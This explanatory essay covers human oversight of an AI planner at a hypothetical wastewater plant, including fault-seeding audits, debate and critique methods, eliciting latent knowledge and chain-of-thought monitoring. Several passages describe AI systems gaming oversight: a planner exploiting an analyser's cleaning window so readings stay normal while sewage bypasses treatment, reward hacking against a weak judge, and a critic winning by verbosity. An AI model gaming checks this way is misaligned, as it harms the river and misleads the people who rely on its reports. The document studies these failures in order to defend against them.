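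The auditor should also ask how often the planner produces a harmful plan when nobody intervenes. The EDPS warns against using people as a safety net that excuses a defective system. At the invented plant, halving the share of harmful plans from 0.1% to 0.05% would cut the number that get through from 14 to seven. Staff would have to raise their catch rate from 60% to 80% to get the same result, and the supplier may find it easier to improve the planner.

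The framework by Gaube and colleagues has three layers. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs, those in the systemic layer change the system so that the error doesn't return, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. The auditor can also pick three missed faults and ask for the records of what followed each one. Somebody should have recorded why the operator missed the fault, an engineer should have changed something, and a later test should show whether the change worked. If the records end at "operator reminded to take care", only the real-time layer exists.

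Neither source provides evidence that such an audit reduces harm. The EDPS paper is mainly about decisions that affect people's rights, such as welfare payments and medical diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but did not measure whether oversight then improved. They define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, and a completed template can't show that. Test results come closer to showing it, so the auditor should spend more time on them than on the paperwork.

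### When the planner goes back to advisory mode

The plant should fix its thresholds before the first test, while nobody knows whom they will embarrass. They might look like this:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff catch 12 or fewer of 20 seeded faults in time | All the planner's decisions return to advisory mode |
| Staff miss the same kind of fault twice in a row | The decisions that this fault affects return to advisory mode |
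| A switch to fallback control fails, even once | Advisory mode until engineers have repaired and retested the switch |
| A harmful plan comes to light only through a laboratory result or a river survey | Advisory mode while staff find out why nobody saw it |
| Staff have completed fewer than 20 tests in the past year | Advisory mode, because the evidence is out of date |

The threshold of 12 balances the risk of taking the planner away from a good team against the risk of leaving it with a poor one. Staff who catch 80% of faults in the long run will score 12 or lower only about 3% of the time, while staff who catch 50% will do so about 87% of the time. The test is much less decisive between those rates, and a team that catches 60% has a 58% chance of triggering the response. The plant should judge each block of 20 separately, because recalculating the score after every test would create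 many more chances to hit the threshold by accident.

Advisory mode protects the river because operators can let most of the planner's recommendations lapse. It protects much less if staff missed faults in plans held for their approval, since someone who approves a bad plan on the screen will probably also enter it by hand. In that case the plant should switch the planner off and run on fallback control.

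To return to closed loop, staff should fix the cause and then catch at least 15 of 20 new faults. A team that really catches 80% of faults passes this test about four times in five, and one that catches 50% passes about one time in 50. At the usual pace, 20 tests take six months, and the plant could lose up to 110,000 kWh of savings. If the plant manager ran them all in a single week, everyone would be expecting faults, and the score would be a poor measure of how well staff catch them on an ordinary Sunday night.

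## When no one on site can follow the planner's reasons

Whoever inserts a seeded fault understands it, so these tests can't show how staff would handle a decision that nobody understands. Suppose the planner at the hypothetical wastewater plant starts raising the oxygen set point from 1.5 to 1.9 mg/L in small steps and then lowering it again, every hour on dry nights. The pattern stays within the operating envelope, ammonia hardly changes, and the plant uses 40 kWh less electricity a night. The operator wants to know why the pattern works, but nobody on site can explain it.

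People don't always need the planner's reasons to check its decisions. The operator could check the schedule for emptying the storm tank by multiplying pumping rates by hours. The oxygen pattern is harder to check because its side effects depend on what the bacteria do, which no quick calculation can predict.

### Three kinds of incomprehensible plan

Staff may be unable to follow the planner's reasons because they lack time or specialist knowledge, or because no person can reconstruct those reasons at all.

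| Kind of plan | How it might apply to the oxygen pattern | Signs that staff can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable with time | Short spells of low oxygen help bacteria to remove nitrate, which an engineer works out in two days | Reviewers can't predict the planner's next action in 15 minutes, but can after a day's study |
| Understandable only to specialists | The pattern avoids an inefficient range of blower speeds that only the manufacturer's engineers know about | Those engineers can predict the next action, and plant staff can't, however long they study |
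| Beyond any person | The set point results from thousands of small interactions in a neural network | Specialists give conflicting explanations, none of them predicts the next action, and overrides usually make results worse |

The plant can test with little effort whether someone can predict the planner's decisions. Staff pick 30 past situations, ten each in which the planner raised, lowered or kept the oxygen set point. A reviewer sees the measurements and forecasts for each situation and says which decision the planner made. Guessing would get about ten right. If the operator gets 12, she has shown very little, because guessing would do at least that well 28% of the time. If the blower manufacturer's engineer gets 24, he can probably follow the planner.

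A convincing explanation should also predict what happens when something changes. If the blowers' speed range explains the pattern, the pattern should disappear in a simulation of blowers with a different range.

Overrides are harder to interpret because operators tend to override on difficult nights, when results may be worse anyway. For harmless decisions, the plant could toss a coin each time an operator wants to override, and apply her choice only on heads. If ammonia and electricity use are usually worse after heads than after tails, the planner controls both better than she does, though she may still be right about something it doesn't measure.

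### Allowing only plans that people can check

The simplest response is to refuse any plan whose effects staff can't check in the time available. Engineers at ENEOS Materials did something similar during training, sending the planner back if its behaviour was hard to explain. Readable rules are another option.

Using readable rules instead of the planner lowers performance. Suppose the invented plant's planner saves 600 kWh a day and a set of readable rules would save 400. The plant would lose 73,000 kWh in savings a year, or about $11,000 at 15 cents per kWh. It may also miss some plans that would have been better for the river.

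Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) doubt that such restraint would last. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, a US AI safety non-profit, they argue that if incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to use them despite the risk. That worry applies more to a chemical company with competitors than to a sewage works, which won't lose customers to a rival with lower aeration costs. For a small plant, $11,000 a year looks like a fair price for being able to check what the planner does.

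### Learning from the planner

People might instead learn to understand the planner. Evidence that this is possible comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for ideas missing from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles.

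Before each move, AlphaZero examines many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the line it preferred and a line it rejected, and recorded the network's internal values at each step of both. They then looked for a set of weights, v, that satisfied this condition:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ is the internal values on the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is those on the rejected line. Among the weights that satisfied the condition, the method chose those with the smallest total size, so that most were zero. Each v was a candidate concept, and other positions that met the same condition became puzzles to illustrate that concept.

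Schut and colleagues checked whether each candidate concept could be taught by training an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the concept's puzzles and testing it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games accounted for those concepts too well. Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters, though many of the rejected ones may have been familiar or meaningless.

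The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with no verbal description of the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

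Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward just to provoke a pawn move, then withdrew it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's new position made a queen sacrifice work a few moves later, though the detour had looked pointless.

Schut and colleagues studied four grandmasters without a comparison group, and they call the work a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. Chess is far easier to learn from than a treatment plant, because its rules never change and the whole position is visible, whereas a plant's diffusers clog and its sensors drift. The grandmasters were also in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players.

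The study's bigger limitation for oversight is that it counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. It measured whether people could learn to agree with the machine but did not test whether they could find its mistakes. An operator who had learned to think like the planner might be more likely to accept its errors.

Staff at the invented plant could still use the method. An engineer could collect 40 surprising decisions, including several that turned out badly, and the operator could study 20 and be tested on the other 20. At 15 minutes per decision, that takes ten hours per operator, and she may have to repeat the exercise for every new version of the planner. If she predicts the test decisions no better than she did before studying, the engineer will have learned that teaching by example doesn't work for this planner.

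### Asking another AI to criticise the plan

People who can't find a flaw themselves may still be able to confirm one that somebody points out. Much research on scalable oversight (ways for a weaker overseer to supervise a stronger AI system) relies on this idea. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. In critique, one system proposes an answer and another looks for mistakes in it. Researchers usually compare both with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer.

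Human judges have recently done better with debate than with consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with the wrong general belief. After they read a debate between two copies of an AI model, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, where a single AI model advises the judge, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

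That is progress, but random guessing between two answers would score 50%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance. When AI models served as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a borderline result.

When a planner explains its own plan to the operator, the arrangement is closer to consultancy than to debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. But according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the experiments that found consultancy worse than debate made the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. A planner that is wrong once in a thousand plans would mislead people far less often.

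Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied something closer to plan review. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, reducing the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge mostly summarised the critic's disagreement instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

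Other work suggests that the best format depends on how strong the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

A supplier could also use a critic while training the planner. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solutions. Without a critic, the trained model increasingly produced wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic trained alongside it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. However, in early runs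 without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length. An operator could be just as vulnerable to a long and confident objection.

All these critics may also share the proposer's blind spots, so buying one from a different company helps less than it might seem to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve.

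At the invented plant, a critic with different information would probably help more than one from a different supplier. A critic with access to the maintenance log could flag that a return pump is in the workshop, and the operator could confirm this with one phone call. False alarms would add to her workload, so the plant should first test the critic on seeded faults to see whether it finds the ones that operators miss.

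### Judging results alone

The plant could judge the planner only by its results. For most decisions this works if the results include measurements that the planner doesn't control. The Alignment Research Center's report explains why it might fail with a more capable planner.

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that operates the many locks and devices of a vault protecting a diamond. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they rely on the video. One sequence might stop a thief. Another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. Both videos show a diamond on its pedestal, so choosing sequences by how good their videos look does not favor the first.

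Something similar could happen at the invented plant. Suppose its ammonia analyser cleans itself for 20 minutes every four hours and repeats its last reading until it has finished. If the planner controlled a bypass around the aeration tanks, it could save air by sending sewage through the bypass during those 20 minutes. Every reading would stay normal, but the river would receive badly treated water for two hours a day. An optimiser that tries enough schedules would find this one without any intent to deceive, because it uses less air and the readings look good.

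The environmental scientist might catch it. A sample taken at a random time has a one in twelve chance of falling in those two hours, so 35 samples would give him a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad result. Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are worth having but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might find plans that fool all the sensors, and people would have to keep adding more.

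They propose getting the information out of the system itself. To predict that the camera will show a picture of a diamond, the model has to represent the picture somewhere in its calculations. Researchers could add a component, the "reporter", that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases where people know the answer.

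Two very different reporters would pass that training:

- A "direct translator" converts the model's internal information into an answer.
- A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

In simple cases, people draw the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answer and training can't distinguish them. In the complicated case, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people who prepare the training examples make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

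In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Later work has produced partial methods. Some researchers have found patterns inside models that correspond to particular concepts and used them to monitor behaviour. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* connects the chess study to this work and cites the researcher Collin Burns's argument that methods without human labels should extend to systems more capable than people. These methods are meant to work in typical cases, though, while the Alignment Research Center wanted one that would work even in the worst case. According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page by the research group EleutherAI, there is still no surefire way to recover what a model has represented. A plant therefore can't buy a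 tool that reliably reports what its planner has represented.

The planners in use today are much less capable than the one in the vault story, so random sampling and a narrow set of controls are realistic protection. The invented plant should not connect its planner to a bypass.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A planner built on a language model may write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it chooses an action. Reviewers can read this text, which a numerical optimiser doesn't produce. An operator who reads "the analyser is cleaning, so the reading won't change" has found the problem in plain words.

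Whether reviewers can rely on this text depends on the model's monitorability, which is how well someone reading its reasoning can detect bad behaviour. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran 13 evaluations in 24 test environments and reported that monitoring a model's reasoning is far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. It also found that reasoning models struggled to control their written reasoning, which would make it harder for them to hide anything in it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, based largely on adversarial evaluations.

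Finding something worrying in the planner's reasoning is much stronger evidence that a plan is harmful than finding nothing is that the plan is sound. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful, and a reviewer finds something worrying in the reasoning for 60% of harmful plans and 1% of sound ones. The table shows how the chance of harm changes after she reads the reasoning, and how the results differ if she finds something worrying for only 20% of a newer model's harmful plans.

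| Worrying text appears in | Chance of harm if the text is worrying | Chance of harm if the text looks clean |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of harmful plans | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| 20% of harmful plans | 2.0% | 0.08% |

Clean reasoning from the newer model barely changes the original 0.1%. The reviewer would see more clean text than before and might conclude that the planner had improved. The plant should repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. It should investigate worrying text but never treat clean text as approval. The supplier should not train the model on reasoning that reviewers like or on plans that operators approve.

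### Should human checking limit automation?

One view is that a planner should never have more authority than people can check. A fixed safeguard covers only the dangers that somebody listed, and the building managers who worked with Luo and colleagues found it hard to list them all. A person may notice an odd smell or dead fish without having a rule for either. Somebody also has to answer to the regulator for what the plant discharges, which is difficult if nobody can explain the planner's decision. Manheim and Homewood's argument also supports this view, because someone who can't recognise a bad plan isn't overseeing the planner.

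Others would rather rely on tested automatic safeguards than on a nominal human, someone who approves plans without being able to judge them. Bainbridge had already called this kind of monitoring impossible. An interlock doesn't get tired or defer to the planner, and engineers can test it repeatedly before anyone depends on it. A nominal human can also do harm by delaying urgent actions or replacing good plans with worse ones. And a signature on every plan may reassure managers who would otherwise have paid for a better safeguard.

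Suppose a planner without safeguards would produce 100 harmful plans. Seventy would break a limit that an operating envelope can enforce, and the envelope stops 69 of those. An operator working alone catches 60 of the 100.

| Protection | Harmful plans that get through |
|---|---|
| Operator who catches 60% | 40 |
| Envelope alone | 31 |
| Envelope and nominal human who catches 10% of the rest | 28 |
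| Envelope and operator who catches 60% of the rest | 12 |

On these numbers, the envelope prevents more harm than the operator does, and the nominal human adds almost nothing. But a competent operator behind the envelope prevents more than half of the remaining harm. The figure in the last row is optimistic, because the plans that no limit covers are probably also harder for her to recognise.

The case for safeguards is strongest for fast, familiar dangers such as an overflowing tank, where waiting for a person would make things worse, and weakest for harm that nobody foresaw. Human checking doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen harm either if nobody understands the plan, but restricting such a planner to decisions that people can reverse does help. So the people who want checking to set the limit are right about slow or permanent harm, and a plant should credit any human check only with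 the share of errors it has been measured to catch.

### A decision rule for the invented plant

The plant applies the rule to each kind of decision, starting at the top of the table and stopping at the first row that fits.

| What staff find | What the planner may do |
|---|---|
| They can check the plan's effects in time, and have caught at least 15 of 20 seeded faults in such plans | Keep the authority it already has |
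| They can check the effects, but need longer | Submit the plan earlier; the old setting stays until the review is finished |
| Only a specialist can check them | Recommend only, until the specialist has reviewed the pattern; then act within the conditions that the review covered |
| Nobody can check them | Act only if all three conditions below hold; otherwise readable rules or fallback control make the decision |

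The conditions for a plan that nobody can check are:

1. A tested device outside the planner prevents the worst credible result.
2. The plant and the river recover within a day once staff stop the plan.
3. Independent measurements can detect any harm large enough to outweigh the benefit.

An unexplained split of the work between blowers A and B would meet the conditions. Fallback control takes over if oxygen falls too low, the operator can return the blowers to equal speeds in a minute, and a meter on each blower shows whether the tanks are getting the air they need. An unexplained cut in the iron dose would fail the second condition, because phosphorus in the riverbed can feed algae for years.

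The oxygen pattern meets the first two conditions, since the envelope limits ammonia and a steady set point would end the pattern at once, but not the third. Aboobakar measured high nitrous oxide emissions under some forms of intermittent aeration, and a pattern of rising and falling oxygen might have the same effect. Saving 40 kWh a night avoids about 12 kg of carbon dioxide, which an extra 44 g of nitrous oxide would cancel. If 0.5% of the plant's nitrogen normally escapes as nitrous oxide, 44 g is 1.4% of a day's nitrous oxide emissions, too small a change for the sensor to distinguish from ordinary variation. The pattern would save about $6 of electricity a night, but the operator couldn't tell whether it helped or harmed the climate, and so should tell the planner to hold the set point steady.
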